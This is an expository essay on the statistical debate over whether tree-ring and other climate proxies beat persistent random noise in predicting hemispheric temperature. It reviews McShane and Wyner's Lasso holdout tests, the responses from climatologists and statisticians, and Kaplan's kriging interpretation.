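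The proxies did better than both weak kinds of AR(1) noise, with a lower median error and less variation between blocks. But they did worse than the persistent kinds, empirical AR(1) noise and random walks, which both had lower average errors that also varied less.

White noise did about as well as the calibration mean, because the Lasso used very little of it. Both weak AR(1) kinds did worse than white noise, a result McIntyre and McKitrick call new and surprising and think deserves more investigation. One plausible explanation is that a little persistence produces enough chance correlation in the calibration years for the Lasso to use the noise, but not enough to keep the predictions near the right level in the withheld years. Weak AR(1) noise had been the usual benchmark in climatology, even though it was easier to beat than white noise.

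These results are also a good argument for the stricter standard. If someone had presented the empirical AR(1) series as real proxies and tested them against noise with φ = 0.4, the series would have beaten that noise by a wider margin than the real proxies did. Since worthless series can pass this test so easily, passing it doesn't show that the proxies are any better.

Proxies must beat noise as persistent as themselves, but a random walk is more persistent than nearly all of them. Temperature does not look like a random walk either. Davis and Liu (2011), two statisticians who commented on the paper, found a correlation of about −0.5 between successive year-to-year changes in hemispheric temperature and almost none at longer lags, while the changes in a random walk would be uncorrelated. This pattern is expected from a slowly moving signal with independent noise added each year, the same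 structure that made stock returns so prone to spurious regression. Empirical AR(1) noise is therefore the fairer test, and the proxies failed that one too.

### Where the proxies did well

Averages over 120 blocks can hide differences between them, so McShane and Wyner also looked at each block separately. For every block, they drew 100 new sets of each kind of null series and compared the proxies' error with the range of errors from the null series.

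The proxies were significantly better than white noise on many early and late blocks, but significantly worse on some blocks in the middle of the record. The weak AR(1) noise types had about the same average error as white noise in this comparison, but their errors varied much more from draw to draw. The proxies were significantly better than these types on very few blocks, mostly near the two ends.

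The proxies were not significantly better than empirical AR(1) noise or random walks on any block. On almost every block, the average error from this noise was no higher than the proxies' error.

The proxies do best at the two ends of the record, where climatologists had always tested them. McShane and Wyner suspect that this made researchers overconfident. But the end blocks may be more relevant, because a reconstruction has to extend temperatures backwards from the edge of the record, whereas an interior block has thermometer readings on both sides. Persistent noise can fill such a gap well because the Lasso can fit it to the temperatures on either side.

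McShane and Wyner accept that persistent noise can bridge a gap between two stretches of data, but they still expect real proxies to do better. Proxies are persistent too, so they should also be able to bridge the gap, and if they respond to temperature, they should predict it more accurately within the gap. This is a fair reply when the noise is empirical AR(1), which has the proxies' own lag-one persistence. It is less convincing for random walks, which can bridge a 30-year gap more smoothly than most proxies can.

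The best evidence in the proxies' favour comes from the last block, where McShane and Wyner fitted the Lasso to 1850–1968 and predicted 1969–1998. The prediction from the proxies rose with the warming, which the calibration mean and the ARMA model both missed completely. The predicted and measured year-to-year changes also had the same sign in 21 of 29 cases, more often than chance would suggest (p = 0.026), and were significantly correlated (p = 0.021).

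Slow drift can't easily explain the agreement in yearly changes, because differencing removes most of it. McShane and Wyner therefore concede that the proxies have some ability to predict the last 30 years, when temperatures rose most. But they picked out this single block for closer inspection, and p-values of 0.02 are not especially small for a block chosen that way. Even in this block, the proxies did not differ significantly from persistent noise on RMSE.

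### Mixing noise with the proxies

Another test put proxies and noise in the same regression. McShane and Wyner added 1,138 null series to the 1,138 proxies, ran the Lasso on the combined set, and calculated what share of the selected series were noise. That share should be close to zero if the proxies had much more signal than the noise, and about half if the Lasso couldn't distinguish the two.

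White noise made up 37.8% of the selected series, averaged over the 120 blocks. The share was 43.5% for AR(1) noise with φ = 0.25, 47.9% with φ = 0.4 and 53.0% for empirical AR(1) noise, but only 27.9% for random walks.

McShane and Wyner summarize this by saying that the Lasso selected noise about as often as proxies. That is right for the empirical AR(1) noise, where a standard selection method strikingly showed no preference for tree rings and ice cores over random numbers with the same persistence. But it is too strong with random walks in the mixture, where the Lasso chose about 2.6 proxies for every null series.

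The test counts the selected series without weighting them by their coefficients, which may explain why the figure for random walks is low even though random walks on their own predicted better than the proxies. A few random walks might supply most of the slow movement in the fit while many proxies each contribute a little. The share of noise is therefore a rough measure of how much signal the proxies contain, and I would not use it to rank the five kinds of noise.

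McShane and Wyner also considered that proxies might predict local temperatures better than a hemispheric average, since a tree in Montana responds to the weather in Montana. They therefore ran a two-stage version, first using the Lasso to select, from 1,732 local temperature records, the ones that best predicted the hemispheric average. They then used the Lasso to predict each of those records from the proxies, and combined the predictions into a hemispheric figure. This worked somewhat better than the direct method, but it still didn't beat empirical AR(1) noise or random walks.

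### The ten-component model

Few of the 1,138 proxies reach back to the Middle Ages. McShane and Wyner used 93 that do for their own thousand-year reconstruction. (Mann and colleagues had used only 59 for the year 1000, after applying further quality rules to the tree rings.) They condensed the 93 series into ten principal components. Their model works backwards in time, predicting each year's temperature from those components and the temperatures of the two following years.

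McShane and Wyner tested this model only on the first and last 30 years of the record. For 1850–1879, its RMSE was 0.26 degrees and its predictions were a little too warm. For 1969–1998, the RMSE was 0.36 degrees. The predictions rose at first but missed both the high level and the steep rise of the 1990s. The model missed both even when it was calibrated on those years, which McShane and Wyner took as a sign that these 93 proxies can't detect a sharp warming.

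For the benchmark, they generated 93 null series, reduced them to ten components, regressed temperature on the components, and recorded the RMSE on the same two blocks. They did this 1,000 times for each block and each kind of noise. The table gives the share of runs in which noise had a lower error than the proxy model.

| Null series | First block, 1850–1879 | Last block, 1969–1998 |
|---|---|---|
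| White noise | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Empirical AR(1) | 24.1% | 20.6% |
| Random walk | 16.4% | 32.2% |

The rows differ only in the persistence of the noise, yet the model's result is highly significant in the first three and not significant at the usual 5% level in the last two. This is probably the clearest demonstration of why the choice of null series became so contentious.

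The proxies also did better in this table than in the Lasso test, where persistent noise had the lower average error. Here the proxy model beat persistent noise in 68% to 84% of the runs. McShane and Wyner call the model "at best weakly significant" against such noise, which seems about right. The proxy model may have had a small advantage because it could use two neighbouring temperatures as well as the ten components, while the null runs, as McShane and Wyner describe them, used only the components.

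### Other methods and other blocks

Thirteen sets of comments appeared with the paper, and many criticized its use of the Lasso, 30-year blocks or interior blocks. In *Rejoinder*, McShane and Wyner (2011) report repeating the tests with many other regression methods, with 60-year blocks, with blocks at the ends only, and with local temperatures as the target. They say the results held in every case. One commentator, Kaplan, had independently reached the same result with ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients but doesn't set any to zero.

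With one method, though, the real proxies had lower errors, averaged over all blocks, than every kind of noise, including the persistent kinds. That method, composite-plus-scale, is often used by climatologists. It averages the proxies and then scales the average to match measured temperature. McShane and Wyner weighted the proxies by latitude, so the weights didn't depend on how well each proxy fitted the temperature record.

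McShane and Wyner give two reasons for not making much of the proxies' advantage over persistent noise. The method predicted less accurately than the Lasso, no better than the calibration mean, and much worse than an ARMA model. The advantage also wasn't statistically significant in individual blocks. In addition, a regression with fixed weights can't select the noise series that happen to follow temperature, so persistence does little to improve the noise's predictions.

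These are reasonable points, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the choice of method makes no difference, because the ranking of proxies and persistent noise reversed when the method changed. McShane and Wyner describe their evidence better elsewhere in the same reply, where they call statistical significance fickle and say that it depends on the method, the null series and the block. A narrower finding did hold across the methods, which is that the proxies were never clearly and consistently better than persistent noise on individual blocks.

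Davis and Liu tested for a signal without using null series and also found little. They took the leading principal component of all 1,209 proxies, removed its persistence by fitting an ARMA model, and correlated the remainder with temperature. There was virtually no correlation within the same year. The largest correlations were with temperatures 14 and 28 years later, which makes little physical sense because a tree can't respond to future warmth. Davis and Liu looked at 81 lags, and about four would pass a 5% test by chance. However, their check covers only one component, and others could contain a signal.

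### Why simulate instead of using a t-test

A holdout comparison with simulated null series does not require a t-statistic corrected for persistence. Such corrections exist, but McShane and Wyner say they are valid only if one knows the process that generated the series, and then only in special cases. Neither temperature nor the proxies follow a simple autoregressive process, and with more proxies than years there is no ordinary t-statistic to correct.

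The analyst still has to make assumptions about persistence when deciding how to generate the noise, but this approach makes them visible. The table above shows how the conclusion changes with the kind of noise, which a single corrected t-statistic would have hidden.

The remaining disagreement is over which kind of error matters more. Caspar Ammann and Eugene Wahl objected in 2007 that noise modelled on the proxies' autocorrelation may contain part of the climate signal, which would make the threshold too high. McIntyre and McKitrick reply that if a strong common signal had made the proxies persistent, their slow movements would look alike, and that plots of the 2008 proxies show no such resemblance. That argument counts against a dominant shared signal, but local climates differ, and a weak signal could easily be invisible in a plot.

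McShane and Wyner agree that persistent noise makes a real signal harder to detect. But they argue that a 5% test should pass worthless predictors only 5% of the time, and it can't do that if the noise is less persistent than the predictors. In their view, a researcher who finds the resulting test too weak needs better proxies or a longer record, not noise that is easier to beat. Smerdon (2011) objects that even series built from real temperatures, with realistic amounts of noise added, fail to beat the persistent benchmarks. McShane and Wyner concede that power may well be low, and attribute this to the small effective sample size of the temperature record.

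## The case that persistent noise is too hard a benchmark

Many climatologists, and some statisticians, think that a loss to persistent noise shows very little about the proxies. They argue that the same test rejects even predictors to which the experimenter has added a temperature signal. They conclude that the benchmark was too hard, the regression method was unsuitable, or both.

### Whether the noise contains climate

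In *The importance of the geophysical context in statistical evaluations of climate reconstruction*, Ammann and Wahl (2007) reply to McIntyre and McKitrick's 2005 simulations, which gave random series the autocorrelation of real tree rings. If trees respond to temperature, some of that autocorrelation comes from slow changes in the climate. Noise with the same autocorrelation is then more persistent than the non-climatic part of the proxies, and the skill threshold based on it is too high. The better a proxy follows slow climate changes, the harder its benchmark becomes. Ammann and Wahl warn that this makes Type II errors, or failures to detect a real relationship, more likely.

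The size of the effect depends on how much of a proxy is signal. If signal and noise are independent, a proxy's autocorrelation is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the variance. Mann, Rutherford, Wahl and Ammann estimated in 2007 that a typical proxy is 86% noise, and that this noise has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.32. If the other 14% follows hemispheric temperature, whose lag-one autocorrelation is about 0.6, the proxy's autocorrelation is 0.36, only 0.04 higher than that of the noise alone. To reach 0.5, as a third of the 2008 proxies do, a proxy with this kind of noise would have to be 64% signal, far more than either side claims for a typical proxy.

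At longer lags, such as ten years, noise with φ = 0.32 has almost no autocorrelation, so any that remains in the proxies would have to come from the climate. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the 2005 simulations, which copied the proxies' autocorrelation at every lag, than to McShane and Wyner's empirical AR(1) noise, which copies it only at lag one.

All this assumes that the non-climatic part of a proxy has a short memory, which McIntyre and McKitrick don't accept. They argue that the proxies' slow movements look nothing alike, and they give the example of sediment series from Lake Korttajärvi in Finland, which rise sharply in modern times because bridge building and other construction disturbed the lake. A slow movement in a proxy can therefore have nothing to do with temperature, even when it coincides with warming.

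Ammann and Wahl accept that the warming trend in the thermometer record calls for a stricter threshold. A regression can use random series whose level drops from the holdout period to the calibration period as easily as those whose level rises, because it gives the dropping series negative coefficients. Chance shifts in level then add up instead of cancelling out.

But they think the 2005 test should also have checked whether the model fits the calibration period, as any analyst would. They re-ran it with noise modelled on all the proxies in each segment of the 1998 reconstruction, which seems to fill the gap Bürger pointed out in the same year. They also counted a noise run as a success only if its calibration RE was at least 0.75 times its holdout RE. Ten of eleven segments were then significant at the 95% level, and the disputed one that begins in 1400 was among them, at 99%. The exception,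 which begins in 1600, reached 89%. Wahl and Ammann repeated this result in their 2011 comment on McShane and Wyner, with slightly different totals (ten of twelve segments were significant, and the other two reached 89% and 94%), and complained that McShane and Wyner had left it out.

This shows that the 1998 reconstruction can beat persistent noise under a reasonable-looking rule, but the result depends heavily on that rule. The lowest ratio among their own reconstructions was 0.82, so a cutoff of 0.75 could not exclude any of them, while it removes noise runs that predict the holdout well after a mediocre fit. An analyst might well distrust such a run, but the cutoff would be more convincing if someone had fixed it before seeing the ratios.

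McShane and Wyner reply that temperature's recent level and slope help predict the next few years, and that a regression on any sufficiently persistent series can achieve the same short-term skill. Longer-term changes, they argue, can be predicted only from something that responds to temperature. In their view, Ammann and Wahl credit the proxies with short-term skill that comes from the temperature record itself.

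That is a good argument against weak noise, but it doesn't show that the stricter test could detect a real signal. McShane and Wyner themselves listed four possible explanations for their results: the benchmark was unjustifiably difficult, the proxies were weak, the regression method was a poor choice, or smoothing the series first might have brought out a signal. Telling these explanations apart requires predictors whose signal is known.

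### Thermometer records with added noise

Smerdon made such predictors from thermometer records. The 2008 proxies come from 283 cells of the global temperature grid, so Smerdon picked 283 of the 1,732 available cells at random and added noise to their temperatures. Climatologists call a known climate signal with added noise a pseudoproxy.

One of the five sets had no added noise, and in three others white noise made up 50%, 80% or 94% of the variance. The fifth had 86% red (persistent) noise, with φ = 0.32 to match the 2007 estimate for a typical proxy. A series that is 86% noise has a correlation of about 0.37 with the underlying local temperature, and one that is 94% noise has a correlation of about 0.24.

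Smerdon then ran the Lasso on each set over the same 120 blocks that McShane and Wyner had used. Even the clean thermometer records gave errors, since 283 places don't represent the whole hemisphere, and the errors grew as the noise increased. The sets with 86% red noise and 94% white noise predicted about as well as the real proxies or worse, and both had larger errors than empirical AR(1) noise and random walks.

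Yet both sets contained a usable signal. Smerdon applied the composite-plus-scale method to the northern series, weighting them by area. The composites correlated with the target at 0.73 for the red-noise set and 0.62 for the white-noise set. Smerdon concludes that the Lasso test is prone to Type II errors and can't measure how well proxies record temperature.

The likely reasons are that persistent noise resembles the target, that 30 years is a short gap to fill, and that the Lasso had many random series to choose from. It had 1,138 null series but only 283 degraded temperature records, which put the records at some disadvantage. McShane and Wyner mention this difference in their rejoinder. They also mention that Smerdon drew the grid cells only once and the noise only once per setting, but they doubt that more draws would change the overall result. Smerdon adds that real proxies cluster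 in certain regions, which could make them worse predictors than randomly placed thermometers, but are also concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere, which could make them better.

McShane and Wyner call the experiment clever and accept its main result, but they dispute the evidence that the composites were skilful. They say the correlations of 0.73 and 0.62 are in-sample because Smerdon withheld no years. Over the same years, the Lasso had an RMSE of 0.070 and 0.108 degrees for the two sets, against 0.223 and 0.266 for the composites.

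Using in-sample correlations matters less here than it would for a regression. Area weights don't depend on the target, and rescaling a series leaves its correlations unchanged, so fitting could not have inflated these figures. The Lasso had 283 coefficients to adjust to 149 years, and would be expected to fit them closely whether or not the predictors had any skill. A more serious limitation is that the composites and the target share a century of warming, so a high correlation over the whole record doesn't show how well a composite would perform within a 30-year block.

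McShane and Wyner therefore also tested the composite method on the 120 blocks. With this method, the degraded temperatures beat persistent noise, so the composite method passed the test that the Lasso had failed. But the Lasso predicted at least as well as the composite method in all 13 comparisons, which covered real proxies, degraded temperatures and noise.

They also tried two other ways of degrading the temperatures, and the Lasso always did better with the degraded temperatures than with noise alone. In the first, they left the 283 records intact and added columns of pure noise, so "50% noise" meant 283 intact records and 283 random series. In the second, they multiplied each record by a random number before adding noise, so some records carried a much stronger signal than others.

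McShane and Wyner suggest that these variants may be closer to real data. That is hard to accept for the first variant, which contains hundreds of predictors that explain all of the yearly variation in local temperature. In their original paper, they wrote that very few proxies, if any, explain an appreciable part of it. The second variant is more realistic, and they also used it against Tingley.

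### A thousand copies of the same signal

Tingley (2011), in *Spurious predictions with random time series*, used an artificial target, a straight line plus AR(1) noise:

y(t) = 0.25 t + ε(t), for t = 1 to 149,

where ε has φ = 0.4 and yearly shocks with variance 1. Tingley made 1,138 copies of this target and added independent white noise to each. The signal-to-noise ratio, which here is the standard deviation of the target divided by that of the noise, ranged from 4 down to 1/8. For comparison, Tingley generated 1,138 AR(1) series unrelated to the target, with φ between 0 and 1.

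Tingley then fitted two models, the Lasso and composite regression, to 119 of the 149 values and predicted the other 30. Composite regression averages all the predictors and regresses the target on that average. Over 1,000 repetitions, composite regression predicted better than the Lasso at every noise level. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/4, the Lasso's RMSE was about 7.5 times as large. The Lasso also predicted better with sufficiently persistent random series than with the noisier copies of the target. McShane and Wyner found the same pattern with real proxies.

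Averaging works so well here because it reduces the noise and leaves the target intact. At a ratio of 1/4, the noise in each copy has four times the standard deviation of the target, so a single copy has a correlation of only 0.24 with the target. Averaging 1,138 copies divides the standard deviation of the noise by √1138, or about 34, which raises the correlation to 0.99.

The Lasso loses most of this advantage because it sets most coefficients to zero. If it kept ten copies and weighted them equally, their average would have a correlation of 0.62 with the target. In practice it would do worse, because it selects copies whose noise happened to match the target during calibration, and that chance match doesn't continue into the holdout.

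Craigmile and Rajaratnam (2011), two statisticians who also commented on the paper, explain more generally that the Lasso suits problems with a few strong predictors among many useless ones, such as finding the few genes linked to a disease. When many predictors each have a small effect, it can drop a large share of them even though together they predict well. It also can't select more predictors than there are observations, and it shrinks the coefficients of those it keeps. Craigmile and Rajaratnam suggest ridge regression or the elastic net, which combines the ridge and Lasso penalties.

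Tingley puts the same point in Bayesian terms. Using the Lasso amounts to assuming in advance that each coefficient is probably close to zero. If every proxy responds weakly to the same climate, it makes more sense to pull the coefficients towards a common value and let the data determine that value.

McShane and Wyner first object that Tingley ran the Lasso in an unusual way. Tingley fixed the penalty λ at 0.05 times the smallest value that sets every coefficient to zero, which is a very light penalty. When McShane and Wyner chose λ by cross-validation, as in their own paper, the Lasso's error was about half as large. But if the improvement was similar at a ratio of 1/4, the Lasso would still be nearly four times worse than the average.

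They also think the simulation unfairly favours averaging, because no method could compete with an average that is almost identical to the target. In some settings, the average predicted the target about 13 times better than the equation that had generated it, even with the correct parameters, because the average of the copies contains each year's random shock, which can't be predicted from the equation. Ridge regression had errors up to six times those of the average, and in the noisiest settings it was worse than the Lasso. The target is also unlike real temperature, because its linear trend accounts for about 99% of its variance. This gives random walks with a steady drift an unusually good chance of matching it.

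The result reversed when McShane and Wyner multiplied the target by a different random slope in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. In the case with the least noise, the average now had more than five times the error of the Lasso. As the slopes became more variable, the average did even worse relative to the Lasso.

But besides making the copies unequal, these slopes make the average variance of the signal in a copy ten times what it was, while the noise stays the same. About 30 of the 1,138 copies have a slope of at least 7 in either direction, and the Lasso is good at finding such strong predictors. About 37% of the slopes are negative, so many copies cancel each other out in the average. Climatologists usually know from the physics whether a proxy should rise or fall with temperature, and can flip it before averaging. They can get this wrong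 (McIntyre and McKitrick say that the Korttajärvi sediments entered the 2008 data upside down compared with their original publication), but surely not for a third of all proxies.

So each simulation favours one side's method. Tingley's copies all respond equally to temperature, but real proxies don't, and there is little sign that a few of them are very strong, which would suit the Lasso. McShane and Wyner's better reply is that they ran the elastic net and Tingley's modified Lasso on the real proxies, and neither changed the conclusion. Composite regression didn't beat the persistent noise either. McShane and Wyner also concede that Tingley may have found something important. If pure noise can score better in a test than predictors that contain a signal, then many weak proxies may never reach statistical significance against persistent noise, whatever the method.

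### Data screening and the choice of method

Schmidt, Mann and Rutherford (2011) object to McShane and Wyner's data as well as to the Lasso. For the year 1000, McShane and Wyner started from 95 proxy series. In 2008, Mann and colleagues had used only 59 of these, excluding 36 tree-ring records that had fewer than eight cores in that period. Schmidt and colleagues also removed four sediment series that construction may have contaminated, including those from Korttajärvi, which left 55.

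These choices affect the reconstruction. McShane and Wyner put the probability that 1997–2006 was the warmest decade in a thousand years at 80%. With the 55 series and the same ten-component model, Schmidt and colleagues got 86%. They think ten components overfit the data, and with four they got up to 99%. They say that figure ignores possible problems in the data and varies with the method, so they keep to the more cautious verdict of "likely".

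McShane and Wyner call the screening ad hoc, and say that the reconstructions from the two sets of proxies hardly differ compared with their yearly variation and overall uncertainty. Malcolm Hughes, who proposed the screening rules, defended them in a comment under Schmidt and Mann (2010), in *Responses to McShane and Wyner*. If N cores from one site have an average correlation of r with each other, a standard measure of how well their mean represents all the trees there is

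N r / (1 + (N − 1) r).

The rules require r to be at least 0.5. At that minimum, the measure is 0.80 with four cores and 0.89 with eight, and further cores add little. This is a sensible reason to leave out thinly sampled records, and Mann and colleagues had adopted the rule before the dispute began. However, the rule has little bearing on the main noise test, because the missing cores are a problem in the Middle Ages and the Lasso test covered only 1850–1998. Screening could matter for the ten-component test, which relied on the long series.

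The number of components is also disputed. McShane and Wyner report that the supposedly objective rules for choosing it, applied correctly, select anything from two to 57. They found mistakes in how Schmidt and colleagues applied these rules. Schmidt and Mann admit one mistake but say the corrected calculation still gives four components.

To compare methods, Schmidt and colleagues used two climate-model simulations of the past thousand years, in which the true temperature is known. They took temperatures from 59 or 104 places, added red noise at the level they consider typical of real proxies, calibrated each method on 1856–1980, and tried to recover the earlier centuries. The Lasso and the principal-component regressions underestimated past changes. RegEM, which Mann and colleagues used in 2008, gave the best results. It treats past temperatures as missing values and fills them in step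 by step. Schmidt and colleagues argue that testing a method that works badly can't show that no method works.

In their rejoinder, McShane and Wyner dispute the size of these differences. Schmidt and colleagues had fitted the regressions to temperatures for 1856–1980, then shifted each set of predictions by its own average over most of the twentieth century. McShane and Wyner say this shift biased the predictions. When they corrected it, the errors fell by 15–20% and the methods looked much more alike. Schmidt and Mann answer that they had centred the proxies properly and that the shift was only a plotting convention, but that doesn't explain why the errors changed.

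McShane and Wyner also compared the simulations with real data. The simulated temperatures were smoother than the measured ones, and the simulated proxies had a noticeably different spread of autocorrelations. On the real proxies, RegEM gave almost the same reconstruction as an ordinary regression on four components, so its advantage in the simulations may not carry over to real data.

However, McShane and Wyner couldn't get the RegEM code to work in time, so they used fits that Schmidt and colleagues had supplied, which can't be used to predict new holdout blocks. RegEM, the method that climatologists trusted most, therefore seems to be missing from the rejoinder's long list of methods that failed against persistent noise.

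### Why the composite did no better than the mean

Composite-plus-scale was the method that gave the real proxies a lower average error than every kind of noise. They also did better on most individual blocks. Their advantage was highly significant on the first few and last few blocks, but only against weak noise.

The five kinds of noise had nearly the same error. Ammann and Wahl's point about signs helps explain this, because fixed weights can't flip the random series to make their chance shifts line up. McShane and Wyner see this as a weakness in the test, which no longer checks whether the proxies merely imitate the target's persistence. They also discount the whole result because the composite predicted no better than the calibration mean.

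That comparison is harsher than it looks. The method scales the composite until it varies as much as measured temperature. If the composite has a correlation of r with a target whose standard deviation is σ, and the two have the same mean, the mean squared error is

2σ²(1 − r).

Predicting the mean every year gives σ². The composite therefore has to reach a correlation of 0.5 just to break even. (The formula fits the figures for Smerdon's composites, where correlations of 0.73 and 0.62 went with errors of 0.223 and 0.266. Both pairs imply a σ of about 0.30 degrees.)

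With a correlation of 0.4, the composite's RMSE would be about 10% larger than the mean's. Multiplying the composite's departures from the mean by 0.4 would make its RMSE about 8% smaller than the mean's, even though rescaling adds no information. A composite can therefore fail to beat the mean and still contain a moderate signal, although the formula leaves out differences in level between real blocks and the calibration period. The failure is still a fair criticism of the method as a way of predicting single years.

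### What a failed test is worth

Proxies that contain a signal are almost as likely to fail a low-power test as proxies that don't. Suppose we give a set of proxies a 50% chance of containing a signal, then run a test at the 5% level that would detect a real signal 10% of the time. The proxies would fail 90% of the time with a signal and 95% of the time without one, so a failure lowers the probability of a signal only to 49%. If the test could detect a real signal 80% of the time, a failure would lower it to 17%.

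Smerdon's experiment suggests that the Lasso test has low power, at least for predictors as noisy as proxies are thought to be. If so, McShane and Wyner's result is only weak evidence that the proxies contain no signal. But a failed test never raises the probability of a signal, however low its power. Thermometer records with 86% noise also fail the test, but this doesn't show that the proxies resemble them in any other way.

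Wahl and Ammann go further, writing that when random series outperform predictors "known to contain useful information", the fault must lie in the model. That is right for Smerdon's series, which contain a signal by design. For the proxies, the argument is circular unless other evidence shows that they contain useful information, because that is what the test was meant to determine. Smerdon says that laboratory work, field observations and models of how proxies form provide this evidence, and that reconstructions of hemispheric temperature were never the main evidence that proxies record climate. This is good evidence that a tree responds to its local climate, but it doesn't show how accurately a weighted combination of trees, corals and lake beds can estimate the temperature of a hemisphere.

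Both sides agree that the thermometer record is too short. Ammann and Wahl describe this as a limit that scientists must accept, and say the warming trend in the record makes it worse. McShane and Wyner suspect that the short record explains why the Lasso failed Smerdon's test, and they expect every method to have low power until someone finds proxies that follow temperature closely from year to year.

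## The case for testing what predictors add to the target's own persistence

In a comment on McShane and Wyner's paper, the climate scientist Alexey Kaplan (2011) examined why persistent random series could predict temperature better than proxies. He found that a regression on a thousand such series is a respectable method of interpolating temperature between measured years. On this view, the noise test compares two useful models, one based on proxies and one on temperature's own persistence, so the model that predicts less well may still be useful. It is better to test whether proxies improve a prediction that already uses persistence.

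### How random series interpolate temperature

Kaplan used ridge regression in place of the Lasso. With p predictors, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + pλ Σβ².

Its errors on the 120 holdout blocks were smaller than the Lasso's, but the ranking was much the same, and noise with φ of 0.9 or more still predicted better than the proxies.

Unlike the Lasso, ridge regression has an explicit formula for its predictions. Let X be a table with a row for each year and a column for each predictor, and let S = XXᵀ/p. The entry of S for any two years is the average, over all predictors, of the product of their values in those years. It is large when the two years look alike across the predictors. Without an intercept, the predictions for the holdout years are

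ŷv = Svc (Scc + λI)⁻¹ yc.

Here yc contains the measured temperatures of the calibration years, Scc compares calibration years with each other, and Svc compares holdout years with calibration years. I is the identity matrix, so λ affects only the diagonal. The predictors enter the formula only through S. Each prediction is therefore a weighted sum of measured temperatures, with weights that depend on how similar the years' predictor values are.

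Now suppose the predictors are independent AR(1) series with variance 1. The product of two values k years apart has an expected value of φ to the power k, and the average over many series comes close to it. With 1,138 series, an entry of S typically misses its expected value by only 0.03 to 0.04. Two years then look alike only if they are close in time. As p grows, S approaches the autocovariance matrix of the noise, Φ, and the predictions approach

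ŷv = Φvc (Φcc + λI)⁻¹ yc.

This formula no longer has a random component. It is simple kriging, applied to time instead of space. Geologists use kriging, for example, to estimate the grade of ore at a spot where nobody has drilled. They take a weighted sum of measurements from other spots, with weights that minimise the expected squared error given how quickly correlation falls with distance. "Simple" means that the mean is assumed to be known. Here, distance is the number of years between two dates, and λ allows for variation that is independent from year to year.

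Kaplan checked this using 100 sets of null series with φ = 0.99. Over the 120 blocks, their average holdout RMSE typically differed from that of simple kriging by 0.0054 degrees. The real procedure also includes an intercept and standardises each series, which gives a slightly different limit that is harder to interpret. With that limit, the difference fell to 0.0013 degrees. Both differences are tiny next to holdout errors of a few tenths of a degree.

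The formula also helps explain some of the earlier results. For white noise, Φvc is zero, so the prediction is the mean. For the empirical AR(1) noise, S approaches an average over series with different values of φ, and the most persistent series contribute most of that average at long gaps. If a tenth of the series have φ = 0.95 and the rest have φ = 0.3, the average correlation between values ten years apart is 0.06. If every series had the average φ of 0.365, that correlation would be 0.00004. This is probably why noise with φ = 0.4 did so much worse than noise with the proxies' full spread of persistence.

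The derivation is exact only for ridge regression. The Lasso selects individual series, so its results depend more on which random series are available. Still, the similar ranking suggests that the Lasso interpolates in much the same way.

Kaplan also objects to how McShane and Wyner calculated significance. They kept the temperatures fixed and randomised the predictors, whereas a conventional test keeps the proxies fixed and works out how the error varies when the temperatures are random. With more than a thousand predictors, each random set gives almost the same error, so the p-value can jump from near 0 to near 1 when the proxies' error changes only slightly. The p-value shows whether the proxies beat kriging on that block, but not whether they would do so again with different weather.

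### Near and far from a measured year

A small example shows why kriging is so hard to beat in a 30-year gap. Suppose the target really has the covariance Φ with φ = 0.99, and λ = 0. Take a year midway between two known years, each 15 years away. Its correlation with each of them is 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and their correlation with each other is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. Kriging multiplies the sum of the two known values by 0.494, which is almost the same as taking their average. The unexplained share of the variance is

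(1 − 0.74) / (1 + 0.74) = 0.15.

Fifteen years beyond the end of the record, there are known years on only one side, and 26% of the variance (1 − 0.74) is unexplained. Three hundred years beyond the end, the correlation with the last known year is 0.05, and 99.8% of the variance is unexplained.

A φ of 0.99 is compatible with a lag-one autocorrelation of nearly 0.6 if the temperature series also contains independent yearly noise. Suppose a slow component with φ = 0.99 accounts for 61% of the variance and the noise for the other 39%. The lag-one autocorrelation is then 0.6, and successive year-to-year changes have a correlation of −0.49, very close to the −0.5 that Davis and Liu found in the hemispheric record. A plain AR(1) series with φ = 0.6 would give only −0.2. When a record combines a slow component with yearly noise, kriging needs a positive λ and averages over many nearby years instead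 of relying on two. It can predict the slow component well, but not the yearly noise.

### Adding proxies to a persistence model

Kaplan points out that modern systems for analysing observations combine data sources of different accuracy rather than discarding the less accurate ones. Proxies and persistence can be combined in the same way, and then even a poor proxy can add information.

To continue the example, suppose an average of proxies equals the target plus independent noise with three times the target's variance. Its correlation with the target is 0.5, and on its own it leaves 75% of the variance unexplained. If persistence leaves a share u unexplained, the best combination of persistence and that year's proxy value leaves

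1 / (1/u + 1/3).

| Year to predict | Persistence alone | Proxy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between known years 15 years away | 15.0% | 75% | 14.2% |
| 15 years beyond the record | 26.0% | 75% | 24.0% |
| 300 years beyond the record | 99.8% | 75% | 74.9% |

The proxy performs much worse than persistence in the first two rows, although it contains a real signal. Three hundred years out, it provides nearly all the available information. This supports Kaplan's complaint that McShane and Wyner compare one skilful model with another and "conclude that a loser is useless".

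Kaplan's remedy of testing for added value is a fairer comparison than testing proxies against noise, but it doesn't solve the problem of low power. In the table, adding the proxy reduces the error variance midway through the gap by only 5% and the RMSE by about 2.4%. An improvement that small would be very hard to detect in 149 years of data.

The remedy has two steps. The analyst first combines the proxies with a model of the target's persistence, such as an autoregression, and then tests how much the proxies contribute to the combination. The ten-component model of McShane and Wyner already has a suitable form. With x₁ to x₁₀ as the components, it is

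y(t) = β₀ + β₁x₁(t) + … + β₁₀x₁₀(t) + β₁₁y(t + 1) + β₁₂y(t + 2) + ε(t).

Setting β₁ to β₁₀ to zero leaves an autoregression, and the test is whether the ten proxy terms improve on it.

Davis and Liu reached a similar position from time-series analysis. They note that a pure time-series model can often forecast as well as one with many predictors, and that a predictor unrelated to the target can give spurious results if its dependence over time resembles the target's. They divide the temperature record into roughly three parts: nearly flat until 1920, a slight rise until 1970 and a steep rise after that. A predictor that happened to bend upwards at about the right dates would match much of this slow movement. Davis and Liu suggest using a transfer-function model, which relates the target to current and earlier values of a few carefully chosen predictors, instead of searching through a thousand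 proxies.

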